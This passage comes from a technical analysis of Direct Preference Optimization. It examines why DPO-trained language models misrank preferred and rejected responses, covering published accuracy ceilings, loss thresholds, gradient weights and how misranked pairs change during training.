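The measured accuracies of 40% to 54% are 19 to 59 points below the median ceilings of 73% to 99%. The smallest gap is slightly too large because the 54% matches the base version of Gemma rather than Gemma 7B IT, which has a normalized accuracy of 55.6% on these pairs in the survey.

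Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' ranking accuracy is far below what the objective would allow. They seem to be right that there is a gap, but there are several reasons to doubt their estimate of its size.

The models had probably not trained on the Alpaca Farm validation pairs, whereas the formula describes a policy optimized perfectly on the pair in question. The validation pairs come from an evaluation set that combines several collections of test prompts, while Zephyr and Tulu 2 both used UltraFeedback for DPO. The developers of Gemma 7B IT and Llama 2 7B Chat have not disclosed most of their training data. A model could fit its own training pairs perfectly and still misrank the validation pairs, so part of the gap may be a failure to generalize rather than to optimize.

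Four votes are also a crude measure of how strongly people prefer a response. Without ties, the only possible results are 3 to 1 and 4 to 0, so the calculation assumes that at least 75% of people prefer the winning response in every pair. Suppose the true share in the running example is 70%, which is too low for the best policy to rank the pair correctly. Four random raters would still favor the chosen response by 3 to 1 or 4 to 0 about 65% of the time, and the calculation would then count the pair as one the best policy ranks correctly.

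Unanimous votes exaggerate the strength of the preference further. With the constant of 0.001, a vote of four out of four gives odds of about 1,000 to 1, which at a beta of 0.1 shifts the log-ratio by 69 nats. Four votes are too few to establish a preference that strong. A common cautious estimate, which adds one imaginary vote to each side, would give odds of 5 to 1 and a shift of 16 nats.

The raw ceilings are hard to reconcile with the formula even if we accept these strengths. The ceiling falls as beta rises, so it should be lowest at a beta of 10, where a unanimous vote shifts the log-ratio by only 0.69 nats. The fine-tuned models from which Zephyr and Tulu 2 started DPO ranked about 42% of these pairs correctly by raw probability. For the optimal policy to reach 90%, the reference model would have to favor the rejected response by less than 0.69 nats in nearly half of all pairs. A single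 token contributes more than that in the running example, so such near-ties should be rare among full-length responses.

The normalized ceilings overstate how much standard DPO can correct the reference model's rankings. Chen and colleagues put the reference model's length-normalized probabilities into the formula, which applies the whole shift to the average log-probability per token. For a 100-token response, a shift of 1.1 in the average corresponds to about 110 nats in the sum, whereas standard DPO at a beta of 1 would shift the sum by only 1.1 nats after a 3-to-1 vote. These ceilings would suit a version of DPO that trains on average log-probabilities.

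### A much lower ceiling from reward scores

Yang and colleagues applied the same condition to the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B and reached a very different result. At a beta of 0.1, they found that the optimal policy would misrank 45.5% of the pairs, for an idealized ranking accuracy of 54.5%. The optimal shift averaged only 0.20 nats, while the reference model's log-ratios had a standard deviation of 46.69 nats.

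On these figures, perfect training would barely reduce the share of pairs that a model misranks. This is clearest for the reference models that Yang and colleagues deliberately weakened. Those models misranked 53.2%, 56.9% and 60.1% of the pairs, and their optimal policies would still misrank 52.9%, 56.8% and 60.0%.

An average shift of 0.20 nats at a beta of 0.1 implies an average reward difference of 0.02. If reward differences are log-odds, as the Bradley-Terry model requires, 0.02 means that 50.5% of raters prefer the chosen response. That preference is implausibly weak for pairs made up of the responses a reward model scored highest and lowest. Yang and colleagues do not explain how they obtained the reward differences. If they used the reward model's scores directly, 0.02 may be a substantial difference on that scale.

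Kruzhilov's analysis shows that, in general, DPO's beta equals the KL penalty coefficient divided by the scale of the annotators' noise, which is how large a reward difference must be before raters notice it reliably. The usual derivation sets that scale to 1, so beta and the KL coefficient are equal. If a score difference of 0.02 instead corresponded to a 75% preference, the noise scale would be about 0.018, and RLHF on these scores with a KL coefficient of 0.1 would match DPO with a beta of about 5.5. DPO with a beta of 0.1 would shift such a pair by 11 nats, compared with 0.20 nats if the noise scale were 1.

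By a rough calculation, the ceiling on ranking accuracy for the same model and the same pairs ranges from about 55% to 94%, depending only on how strong the preferences are assumed to be. The calculation assumes that the reference log-ratios follow a normal distribution with the reported spread, centered so that a shift of 0.20 nats leaves 45.5% of pairs in the wrong order. A shift of 11 nats for every pair, which is what a 3-to-1 vote gives at a beta of 0.1, would leave about 37% misranked. The 69 nats that Chen and colleagues would assign to a unanimous vote would leave about 6%.

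The two published ceilings thus differ mainly because Chen and colleagues probably overestimated preference strength and Yang and colleagues probably underestimated it. The difference in beta should have the opposite effect, because the median ceilings of Chen and colleagues should correspond to a beta of 1, which is less favorable to correct rankings than the 0.1 of Yang and colleagues. In the rough calculation, even unanimous votes at a beta of 1 would leave about 40% of pairs misranked, compared with the 1% implied by a ceiling of 99%. The datasets and models differ, but this is another reason to doubt the raw ceilings in the 2024 comparison.

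A better estimate would need many ratings for each training pair, the reference model's log-probabilities and the beta used in training. Without these, the evidence that DPO models fall short of their optimum is stronger than the evidence for any particular size of the shortfall.

### Training on single labels

Both ceilings assume that training uses the true preference probabilities. Ordinary DPO datasets instead give one label per pair, and the loss treats that label as certain. The pair's loss is then $-\log\sigma(m)$, which keeps falling toward zero as the margin $m$ grows and never reaches a minimum. Wills and colleagues prove the general result that a preference of exactly 100% makes the loss-minimizing margin infinite.

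For a sufficiently flexible policy, minimizing the loss on consistent single labels therefore pushes every training pair into the correct order, regardless of its reference gap or the value of beta. Labels are inconsistent if, for example, the same pair appears twice with opposite labels. Yang and colleagues point out that DPO and RLHF differ here. The RLHF optimum for a given reward has a finite log-ratio, which can still favor the rejected response, while the DPO loss on a hard label keeps decreasing as the log-ratio grows.

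As Chen and colleagues note, a single rater's label is weak evidence that everyone would prefer the same response. If 70% of people prefer one response, a random rater will choose the other one 30% of the time. In the running example, a policy that learned the true probability of 70% would still make the rejected response more likely than the preferred one. To rank the pair correctly, the policy needs a reward margin above 1, and its implicit rewards would then overstate the preference, predicting more than 73%.

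The maximum accuracy therefore depends on the pairs. For a model's own training pairs with single, consistent labels, it is 100%. Meng and colleagues reported a far lower accuracy, about 50%, for a DPO model on its training triples. For new pairs, the true preference probabilities are the better standard, since one rater's label on a training pair can't make other raters' opinions more certain. A policy that reached 100% on its training pairs would probably have memorized many labels that depended on who happened to rate the pair.

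The GPT-2 Medium run on 100 pairs fits this account. Its average log-probability difference kept growing over 1,000 passes, as expected for a loss with no finite minimum. Ordinary training makes only one or a few passes, so it ends far from that limit.

### Preferences that no score can represent

The formula also assumes that some set of rewards reproduces people's preferences. This can fail even when raters agree on an order. Suppose that 75% of raters prefer response A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 75% prefer A to C. Rewards that match the first two preferences put A ahead of B by log-odds of 1.10, and B ahead of C by the same amount. A is then ahead of C by 2.20, which means a preference of 90% rather than 75%.

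Wills and colleagues measure this kind of mismatch by adding up the log-odds around a triangle of responses. If $f(y,y')$ is the log-odds that raters prefer $y$ to $y'$, the sum is

$$f(y_1,y_2)+f(y_2,y_3)+f(y_3,y_1)$$

When the log-odds are differences between rewards, each reward is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is zero. In the example, the sum is $1.10+1.10-1.10=1.10$. The triangle-curl is the square of this sum, averaged over prompts and random triples of responses. Wills and colleagues prove that the triangle-curl is zero exactly when the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

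They also show that triangle-curl limits how low the DPO loss can go. For a policy flexible enough to represent any rewards, the remaining excess loss is at most the triangle-curl divided by 24. If all true and predicted preference probabilities stay between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, the excess is also at least $\delta^2/6$ times the triangle-curl.

These bounds concern the loss and, through it, the implicit-reward accuracy. The example shows the effect on ranking accuracy more clearly. If the dataset compares all three pairs equally often, the rewards with the lowest DPO loss put A ahead of B by about 0.76 instead of 1.10, because a larger gap would make the predicted lead of A over C too large. At a beta of 0.1, the shift toward A over B is then about 7.6 nats instead of 11. If the reference model favors B by 10 nats, the best policy would misrank this pair, although the formula of Chen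 and colleagues would put a 75% preference above the threshold.

If the dataset compared only A and B, the policy could fit their 75% preference exactly and the shift would be 11 nats again. The optimum therefore depends on which pairs people compare as well as on what they prefer. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that, for general preference probabilities, DPO has a unique optimal policy for a given reference model and way of sampling responses, but that this policy usually has no closed form. The simple formula for the ratio applies in the special case of Bradley-Terry preferences.

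A dataset with one pair per prompt contains no triangles, so a sufficiently flexible policy can fit each pair separately. The problem arises when a dataset has several comparisons for the same prompt, or when one asks how well a policy could match people's preferences over all possible responses. Its size in practice is unknown, since Wills and colleagues leave estimating triangle-curl from real data to future work.

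### Policies that cannot fit the reward

The derivation also assumes that the policy can represent any probability distribution over responses. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) confirm in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that, with unlimited data and exact optimization, DPO and RLHF both recover the optimal policy if the models can represent the true reward and the optimal policy. A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so changing the probability of one response also changes others.

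*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when the optimal policy is unattainable, DPO finds the attainable implicit rewards whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones in KL divergence. Each pair of responses is weighted by how often it appears in the data, so fitting a frequent comparison can make the policy fit a rare one worse.

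Their example has three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta=0$, where all three are equally likely. Raising $\theta$ makes the first response more likely and the second less likely, and no value of $\theta$ can raise both relative to the third.

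Suppose the dataset mostly compares the first response with the third. People tend to prefer the first, so DPO raises $\theta$ to match that preference, which also lowers the probability of the best response. In a numerical version of the example, the policy ends with probabilities of 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32, and its average reward falls from 1 to 0.895. If the data had mostly compared the first response with the second, DPO would have lowered $\theta$ and favored the best response.

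All three reference gaps are zero in this example, so the formula predicts that the optimal policy will rank every pair correctly at any beta. But the policy that minimizes the DPO loss makes the best response the least likely of the three, so it misranks both pairs that contain it. Its ranking accuracy on the dataset would still be high, because nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, which it ranks correctly.

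The example assumes unlimited preference data and an exact minimum, so noisy labels and poor optimization do not cause the failure. According to Gopalan and colleagues, RLHF would have raised the average reward even with this restricted policy if it had first learned the true rewards. Their proof relies on an approximation that holds when beta is large and the policy stays near the reference model.

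A policy with one parameter is an extreme case and does not show how often large models behave this way. Gopalan and colleagues also varied the flexibility of models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters by training the last 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their layers, then compared the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses on held-out pairs. Accuracy generally rose as they trained more layers, with smaller gains beyond 75%. This is consistent with limited flexibility lowering ranking accuracy, but training fewer layers also changes how optimization proceeds and how well a model generalizes. The experiment therefore does not isolate how much a narrow policy class lowers the best attainable accuracy.

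## Why a falling DPO loss can leave a wrong ranking in place

DPO training on consistent single labels would eventually rank every pair correctly if it ran forever, but real training stops much earlier. The loss at which a pair's ranking becomes correct depends on the reference gap. For badly misranked pairs, nearly all of the drop in loss happens while the ranking is still wrong.

### The loss at which a ranking turns correct

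Chen and colleagues proved an exact threshold, and the proof takes a few lines. Write $\Delta$ for the policy's log-ratio, $\ell_\theta(y_w)-\ell_\theta(y_l)$. The loss for the pair is then

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta+c)\big)$$

The function $-\log\sigma$ always decreases as its argument grows, so a lower loss always means a larger $\Delta$. The policy ranks the pair correctly when $\Delta\ge 0$, and at $\Delta=0$ the loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. Therefore

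$$\Delta\ge 0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \mathcal{L}\le-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

The threshold depends only on beta and the reference gap. Since the reference model is frozen, anyone can compute the threshold for every pair before training starts. The table gives its value at a beta of 0.1.

| Reference gap $c$ | Rejected response at the start | Loss needed for a correct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | as probable as the chosen one | 0.693 |
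| 2 nats | 7 times as probable | 0.598 |
| 10 nats (running example) | 22,000 times as probable | 0.313 |
| 50 nats | $5\times10^{21}$ times as probable | 0.0067 |

Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693. In the running example, training has reduced the loss to 0.513, about halfway to the 0.313 threshold for ranking the pair correctly. At a beta of 0.1, the loss on a pair with a gap of 50 nats can fall by 99% while the pair is still in the wrong order. For large gaps the threshold is close to $e^{-\beta c}$, so at this beta every further 10 nats divides it by about 2.7. At a beta of 1, the threshold for a gap of 10 nats would be 0.000045.

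About 12% of pairs would have a gap above 50 nats if the log-ratios followed a normal distribution with the spread that Yang and colleagues measured for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. The size of the gaps depends partly on where the responses came from. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) found that the reference log-ratios varied less and averaged closer to zero for pairs that the model under study had generated itself than for the original UltraFeedback pairs. But the log-ratios of self-generated pairs can still vary widely, since the pairs of Yang and colleagues also came from the model itself.

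By the same formula, the loss on a correctly ranked pair can rise before the policy gets the order wrong. If the reference model favors the chosen response by 10 nats, $c$ is -10 and the threshold is 1.313, so the pair's loss can nearly double. Chen and colleagues' sanity check required a loss of 0.6 or less on correctly ranked pairs, which is stricter than necessary because any loss up to 0.693 is sufficient.

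Because of this asymmetry, the average loss is a poor measure of ranking accuracy. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset have a gap of 10 nats, the other half have a gap of -10, and training raises every log-ratio by 9 nats. The average loss falls from 0.693 to 0.341, and implicit-reward accuracy reaches 100%. Ranking accuracy stays at 50%, because the policy still ranks the second half incorrectly by 1 nat.

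As Chen and colleagues note, Markov's inequality means that a low enough average loss limits how many pairs can be ranked wrongly. The share of pairs whose loss exceeds some value is at most the average loss divided by that value. If pairs with a gap of 10 nats have an average loss of 0.1, at most 32% of them can be in the wrong order. For pairs with a gap of 50 nats, an average of 0.1 doesn't guarantee any correct rankings, and the average must fall below 0.0067 before the bound does.

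### IPO can misrank a pair at zero loss

With DPO, a loss close enough to zero always means a correct ranking. Identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant intended to limit DPO's overfitting, lacks even this property. It replaces the logistic loss with a squared distance from a fixed target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\left(\Delta+c-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

The setting $\tau$ plays a role similar to beta. The loss is zero when the log-ratio has risen by exactly $1/(2\tau)$ nats from its starting value of $-c$. Chen and colleagues show that if $c$ is larger than $1/(2\tau)$, a policy with zero loss ranks the pair incorrectly. Otherwise, a loss of at most $(1/(2\tau)-c)^2$ guarantees a correct ranking.

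With $\tau$ at 0.1, the target is a rise of 5 nats in the log-ratio. In the running example, the IPO loss starts at 25 and falls to zero when the log-ratio reaches -5, where the rejected response is still about 150 times as probable as the chosen one. The loss then rises again and is back at 25 when the two responses are equally probable, so a policy that corrected this ranking would have an IPO loss no lower than before training.

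A smaller $\tau$ raises the target, but the target must exceed the largest gap in the dataset to correct every pair. For a gap of 50 nats, $\tau$ must be below 0.01, which requires a rise of more than 50 nats on every other pair too. Chen and colleagues suggest instead setting a separate target for each pair that accounts for its reference gap.

### The gradient fades before the crossing

The gradient determines how quickly the loss falls to the threshold, and it slows progress on the pairs whose loss has to fall furthest. For each pair, the gradient's size is proportional to $\beta$ times the weight $\sigma(-m)$, where $m=\beta(\Delta+c)$ is the reward margin.

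*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows in a short derivation that this weight starts at one half for every pair and falls continuously as the margin grows. A pair that the reference model misranks by 50 nats therefore starts with the same weight as a pair it ranks correctly by 50 nats. If both margins grow by the same amount, the two pairs still have equal weights, although only the misranked pair needs correcting.

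At the crossing point, where the two responses are equally probable, the margin is $\beta c$ and the weight is $\sigma(-\beta c)$. The table gives this weight for $\beta = 0.1$ and the full factor, $\beta$ times the weight, which starts at 0.05 for every pair.

| Reference gap | Weight at the crossing | Beta times weight | Time to reach the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nats | 0.450 | 0.045 | 0.16 |
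| 10 nats | 0.269 | 0.027 | 1 |
| 50 nats | 0.0067 | 0.00067 | 56 |

The last column comes from an idealized calculation in which pairs don't affect one another and a given weight always moves the log-ratio by the same amount. The time to reach the crossing is then proportional to $e^{\beta c}+\beta c-1$, so a gap of 50 nats takes 56 times as long to close as a gap of 10. In a real model all pairs share the same parameters, so updates for other pairs can move a pair past the crossing, or push it back, even when its own weight is near zero.

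Yuan and colleagues call this fading "premature satisfaction". In their example, beta is 1, the reference model's log-ratio is -3 and the policy's is -1. The margin is 2 and the weight has dropped to 0.119, although the policy still favors the rejected response. But with a beta of 0.1, the same pair would have a margin of 0.2 and a weight of 0.450, so little signal would be lost. The effect depends on the product of beta and the gap, and a wrong reference ranking alone does little harm if that product is small.

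But a smaller beta also weakens the gradient. Under plain gradient descent, the push at the crossing point is strongest when $\beta c$ is about 1.28, which means a beta of about 0.13 for a gap of 10 nats and about 0.026 for a gap of 50. No single beta therefore suits a dataset with a wide spread of gaps. At the default of 0.1, a pair with a gap of 50 nats gets about an eighth of the push at the crossing point that it would get with the best beta. Adaptive optimizers partly offset this, but they don't restore a pair's weight relative to the other pairs in its batch.

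Sometimes the gradient should fade before the ranking flips. If 70% of raters prefer the chosen response in the running example, the average gradient should reach zero at the optimal log-ratio of about -1.5, where the policy still ranks the rejected response higher. Fading is premature only if people's preference is strong enough to justify reversing the reference model's order.

### A region where the policy improves but still prefers the rejected response

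Yang and colleagues give a name to the stretch between the starting point and the crossing. Their "undesirable solution space" is the set of policies for which

$$-c<\Delta<0$$

For such a policy, the pair counts as correct under implicit-reward accuracy but wrong under ranking accuracy. The running example, with a log-ratio of -6 and a gap of 10, is in this region. No pair is in the region at the first step, because none has improved yet. A misranked pair enters it as soon as it starts to improve.

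Yang and colleagues argue that policies can become trapped because the gradient weakens as the log-ratio approaches zero. However, as they acknowledge, the DPO loss on a hard label keeps falling as the log-ratio rises, so the weaker gradient slows training but does not stop it.

The weight on a pair's gradient starts at one half whatever the reference gap, so their claim that the gradient is small when the reference model is far in the wrong direction also needs correcting. The weight depends on how far the log-ratio has risen and has no special behavior when the log-ratio is near zero. At a beta of 0.1, the weight falls below 0.05 after a gain of about 29 nats. A pair with a gap of 50 nats therefore slows down at a log-ratio of about -21, well before it reaches zero, while a pair with a gap of 5 nats still has a weight of 0.38 when it reaches zero. Fading weights can explain why pairs with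 large gaps remain misranked, but they would not by themselves make pairs stall just below zero, as Yang and colleagues report many of theirs did.

A comparison with older ranking methods makes the same problem visible from another side. A margin ranking loss, or hinge loss, is zero once the score of the better item exceeds that of the worse one by a target margin, and it grows in proportion to any shortfall. The target is normally zero or positive. Yang and colleagues prove that, as beta grows without limit,

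$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\;\to\;\max(0,\,-c-\Delta)$$

This is a hinge loss on the log-ratio with a target of $-c$. When the reference model misranks a pair, the target is negative. In the running example, a log-ratio of -10 satisfies it, and the policy meets that target before the first update.

The limit makes DPO seem to stop pushing sooner than it does. At a beta of 0.1, the smooth curve differs from the hinge by up to 6.9 nats, with the greatest difference at the target. In the running example, the loss has hardly begun to fall where the hinge would already be zero. The analogy correctly shows that DPO measures progress from the reference model's log-ratio rather than from equal probability, but it is a poor guide to where a real run at an ordinary beta ends.

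### What minimizing the loss does guarantee

Because the DPO loss measures progress from the reference model, its guarantees concern relative changes. Wills and colleagues prove that any predictor that minimizes the expected DPO loss also maximizes implicit-reward accuracy. This accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin, and the best margin for a pair equals the log-odds of the raters' preference, which are positive exactly when most raters prefer the chosen response.

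Their bound on the shortfall in accuracy, $\sqrt2$ times the square root of the excess loss, follows in three steps:

- For a single pair, the excess loss is the KL divergence between the true preference probability and the predicted one.
- Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits the difference between the two probabilities to the square root of half that divergence.
- A prediction on the wrong side of 50% costs at most twice that difference in accuracy.

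Averaging over pairs gives the bound, which is loose. With an excess loss of 0.01, the bound allows accuracy to be up to 14 percentage points below the best. The excess has to fall to 0.0001 before the bound guarantees an accuracy within 1.4 points of the best.

These theorems assume an expected loss over the whole population of pairs. They compare a predictor with the best possible function of a prompt and two responses, including functions that no language model could represent and no set of rewards could produce. Wills and colleagues extend the bound to finite datasets and a class of neural networks, but their version adds terms for limited network size, limited data and preferences that violate the Bradley-Terry model.

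Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion: for the kinds of models used in practice, minimizing the DPO loss gives no meaningful guarantee about ranking error unless something enforces a margin between scores. Their theorem makes three assumptions about the set of scoring functions that a model can represent:

- For any given pair, some function in the set ranks it correctly.
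- For any tolerance, however small, there is a prompt with two responses whose scores differ by less than that tolerance under every function in the set. Mohri and Zhong call this equicontinuity, in a weaker sense than the usual one, and have near-synonymous responses in mind.
- The set contains the function that scores every response as zero.

The proof uses a dataset with one such near-synonymous pair, on which all raters agree. Suppose no function in the set can separate the two scores by more than 0.01. The lowest possible loss is then 0.688, and the zero function's loss is 0.693, within 0.005 of the best. But the zero function gives both responses the same score, and the paper counts ties as errors. Lowering the limit on separation brings the zero function's loss as close to the best as one likes, while its error stays at 100%. In DPO, the zero function corresponds to the policy before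 training, whose implicit rewards are all zero.

The two results are compatible because they measure excess loss from different baselines. Mohri and Zhong compare a model's loss with the lowest loss achievable within its own class. Wills and colleagues compare it with the lowest loss any predictor could achieve, which is zero on this pair. Against that baseline, the zero function has an excess loss of 0.693, at which their bound allows any accuracy.

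*Mind the Gap* states in its abstract that driving the loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. This goes further than its theorem and can't be right for DPO's logistic loss. A pair whose implicit rewards are in the wrong order has a loss of at least 0.693, so if the average loss is 0.1, at most 14% of pairs can be in the wrong order. The theorem applies when a model can't get its loss anywhere near zero and someone treats the lowest loss it can reach as a sign of success.

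It is doubtful that language models satisfy the equicontinuity assumption. Mohri and Zhong defend it by arguing that these models are continuous functions in a high-dimensional space. But a model that can rank a pair correctly and scale up its logits (the raw scores from which it computes probabilities) without limit can make the difference between the two responses arbitrarily large, which the assumption rules out. For that case, their later theorem shows that a loss approaching zero does imply correct rankings, provided that the set of pairs is finite, the labels are consistent and certain, and the model can separate all the pairs and scale its logits. The negative result applies better to models that training can change only to a limited extent, such as those in which it adjusts only a small set of added weights.

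These results have a further limitation for ranking accuracy. When they are applied to DPO, the score in both papers is the implicit reward, so Mohri and Zhong's "ranking error" is an error in implicit rewards, not raw probabilities. A guaranteed margin between implicit rewards would determine the order of the raw probabilities only on pairs where that margin is at least $\beta c$.

On a finite training set, a low enough average loss would in principle put every pair below Chen and colleagues' threshold for that pair, which would make every raw ranking correct. For 60,000 pairs with gaps of up to 50 nats, guaranteeing this takes an average loss of about $10^{-7}$. Guaranteeing that all the implicit rewards are in order takes an average of about $10^{-5}$. Ordinary training runs don't come near either value.

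### Did DPO ever promise an absolute order?

A defender of DPO can accept all of this and still deny that anything has gone wrong. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the loss as comparing how far the probabilities of the two responses have shifted relative to the reference model. By that description, DPO worked in the running example, because the rejected response went from 22,000 times as probable as the chosen one to 400 times as probable. The objective didn't require the ratio to drop below one. A low ranking accuracy would then show only that people have evaluated DPO on something it doesn't optimize.

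The defense is stronger in light of what an absolute order would require. Suppose the chosen response is the rejected one plus a useful closing explanation of 20 tokens. At the running example's average of about -1.1 per token, the explanation lowers the log-probability by about 22 nats. A policy could learn to add such explanations every time and still give any particular wording of one a lower probability than the bare answer, because it spreads its probability over many wordings. It would have to concentrate far more probability on a single phrasing to rank the chosen response above the rejected one.

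Chen and colleagues anticipate the objection and reply that people sample responses from the policy, not from its ratio to the reference model. If a model was 22,000 times as likely to give a harmful answer as a safe one before training and is 400 times as likely afterwards, users will still get the harmful answer far more often.

This reply is right about which probabilities govern the output, but it supports a weaker conclusion than it appears to. The two responses in the running example have probabilities of roughly $10^{-53}$ and $10^{-50}$, so the policy will almost never produce either word for word. Their order matters only insofar as it reflects how the policy treats groups of similar responses, and comparing two specific texts gives weak evidence about that. The harmful-answer case is persuasive because it treats two texts as if they were two kinds of behavior.

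The disagreement is about what the reference gap consists of. Yuan and colleagues regard a reference model that favors the rejected response as a misleading prior, and Yang and colleagues point out that people use DPO because the reference model needs correcting. If the gap reflects a tendency toward worse content, a loss that measures progress from it will leave some of that tendency in place. If it reflects length or unusual wording, keeping it does no harm and removing it could make the model's writing worse. The reference model's log-probabilities combine both kinds of preference, and the DPO loss has no term that separates them.

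## What happens to wrongly ranked pairs during training

In 2024, Chen and colleagues followed pairs through DPO runs and found that few wrong rankings were corrected before the model began to overfit. Their examples suggest that the pairs that are hardest to correct are misranked largely because of length, which weakens the case that DPO should have corrected them.

### Few rankings flip before overfitting

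Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, using three random seeds per model. They first fine-tuned each model, then applied DPO. Throughout each run, they sorted a random sample of training pairs into four groups, according to whether the reference model and the current policy each ranked the pair correctly. The sample was 1,000 pairs in the run they describe most fully.

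In that Pythia 2.8B run, fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs were ranked correctly when the validation loss was lowest. The training loss had fallen steadily by then, and the reward margins had grown, mostly on pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly. Chen and colleagues say the other eight runs, whose results appear only as plots, reproduce the main finding.

Such a low flip rate leaves ranking accuracy close to chance. In the 2024 survey, the base version of Pythia 2.8B ranked 46.6% of HH-RLHF training pairs correctly by raw probability. If the fine-tuned version started from about the same level, correcting fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs would raise its accuracy to less than 52%. Any pairs that went from correct to wrong would lower that figure.

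Chen and colleagues report that the loss fell in every group except the pairs that went from correctly to wrongly ranked. For two of the groups, the group's definition alone determines whether the loss ends above or below its starting value of 0.693.

| Reference ranking | Policy ranking | Loss compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Higher or lower |
| Correct | Wrong | Always higher |
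| Wrong | Correct | Always lower |
| Wrong | Wrong | Higher or lower |

If a pair goes from correctly to incorrectly ranked during training, its log-ratio must have fallen, which raises its loss. If it goes from incorrect to correct, its log-ratio must have risen, which lowers its loss. The pairs ranked incorrectly both before and after training are therefore the most informative. Their average loss also fell, so DPO was improving these pairs on average without correcting their ranking.

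Ranking accuracy rose substantially only far past the point of lowest validation loss. Most GPT-2 and Pythia runs reached that point at the end of the first of five epochs. Llama 2, the largest of the three models, was trained for only one epoch because of the cost, so its runs can't show whether the late rise also happens there.

One likely reason for the late rise is that the gradient shrinks on easy pairs, so the harder pairs have more influence on training. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* describes this shrinking gradient for its GPT-2 Medium run. Over repeated passes, a model can memorize the labels of the harder pairs even while its predictions on new pairs get worse.

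Chen and colleagues conclude that the DPO objective is poorly suited to producing high ranking accuracy in practice. The stopping rule is also partly responsible for the low accuracy. When each pair has a single label, the loss keeps falling as the log-ratio grows, but a developer who keeps the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss stops training before most wrong rankings are corrected. Training for longer would correct more of them but would also cause overfitting.

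### How the reference gap determines the final ranking

Chen and colleagues also plotted each pair's loss against its reference gap, using the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The policy ranks a pair correctly if its point lies on or below the dashed curve. The pairs that the reference model misranks are on the right, where the curve drops toward zero.

Before training, every point in such a plot lies on a horizontal line at 0.693. Training can only move points vertically, and it corrects a ranking by moving a point on the right-hand side down through the curve. In the plots, the pairs that the trained policy ranks correctly tend to be those that the reference model already ranked correctly, so most points on the right did not move down far enough to cross the curve.

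The wide spread of reference gaps could produce this pattern even if DPO improved every pair equally. If every pair gained 4 nats, as in the running example, only pairs misranked by 4 nats or less would flip. That would be about 7% of the misranked pairs, assuming a normal distribution with the spread that Yang and colleagues measured for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. Flipping half of the misranked pairs would require a gain of about 30 nats, which at a beta of 0.1 means a loss of about 0.05 on every pair.

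This calculation uses a spread from a different model and dataset, so its close match with the flip rate for Pythia may be a coincidence. Still, it shows that a flip rate below 10% is not by itself evidence that the model learns misranked pairs more slowly than others.

*FocalPO* (2025) cites the finding that DPO can't correct misranked pairs as part of its case for focusing on pairs the model already ranks correctly. However, it describes misranked pairs as those with wrong reward estimates, whereas Chen and colleagues sorted pairs by raw probability.

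### The pairs that are hardest to flip

The pairs with the largest reference gaps are the hardest to correct, judging by the loss threshold. Chen and colleagues print three such pairs from HH-RLHF, along with three that should be easy to correct because their gaps are just above zero. The losses are averages over three seeds of Pythia 2.8B at the lowest validation loss.

| Reference gap (nats) | Loss | Chosen response | Rejected response |
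|---|---|---|---|
| 457.6 | 3.05 | About 150 words of advice on choosing a VPN service | "You're welcome." |
| 423.4 | 2.2 | A list of 20 kinds of bath toy, which breaks off in the last item | A paragraph recommending a "bath horse" |
| 418.7 | 0.95 | A long explanation of brainwashing | A reply that opens by admitting uncertainty |
| 0.45 | 0.16 | Advice that organization is a receptionist's key skill | Similar advice, with the caveat that it depends on the job |
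| 0.28 | 0.19 | A vague reply about holidays in Austria | The user's own question, repeated |
| 0.26 | 0.86 | A joke about putting heavy things in a piano | A warning that this could cause injury |

Chen and colleagues observe that the hard pairs are much longer than the easy ones. In the VPN pair, length can account for the entire gap even if the reference model has no tendency to give curt answers, since 150 words at an average of about 3 nats each come to 450 nats.

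To correct this ranking, the policy would have to make one specific 150-word paragraph more likely than a stock phrase. At a beta of 0.1, the optimal policy would do so only if the odds that a rater prefers the paragraph were nearly $10^{20}$ to 1. Even if raters almost unanimously preferred the paragraph, the odds would fall short of that, so an uncorrected ranking here is not a failure to learn what people prefer.

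Chen and colleagues also say that the preferences in easy pairs are generally clearer, but their printed examples support this only weakly. In one pair, with a gap of -675.9, the rejected response is the question "What is a twice-baked potato?" For such a short question, a gap that large would require an average log-probability of roughly -70 per token. Picking tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would give about -11, so either the printed response is incomplete or the gap is wrong.

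### Some pairs move in the wrong direction

The three hardest pairs all have losses above 0.693, the value at the start of training, so on average they ended up worse than they started. The VPN pair's loss of 3.05 corresponds to a reward margin of about -3. At a beta of 0.1, its log-ratio would have fallen by about 30 nats, adding to an initial deficit of 457.6.

When a pair's margin becomes negative during training, updates for other pairs must have outweighed the pair's own gradient. That gradient still points toward the correct ranking, and its weight grows as the margin falls, reaching 0.95 at a margin of -3, nearly twice its starting value, so a fading gradient can't explain the drop.

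A difference in length between the two responses is a plausible mechanism. If training lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.1 nats, a chosen response of 180 tokens loses 18 nats and a rejected response of four tokens loses 0.4. The log-ratio falls by almost 18 nats, even though training did not specifically penalize the longer response. Log-probabilities did fall for both kinds of response in the GPT-2 Medium run. Between the first and last epochs, the average dropped by 61 nats for chosen responses and 178 nats for rejected ones.

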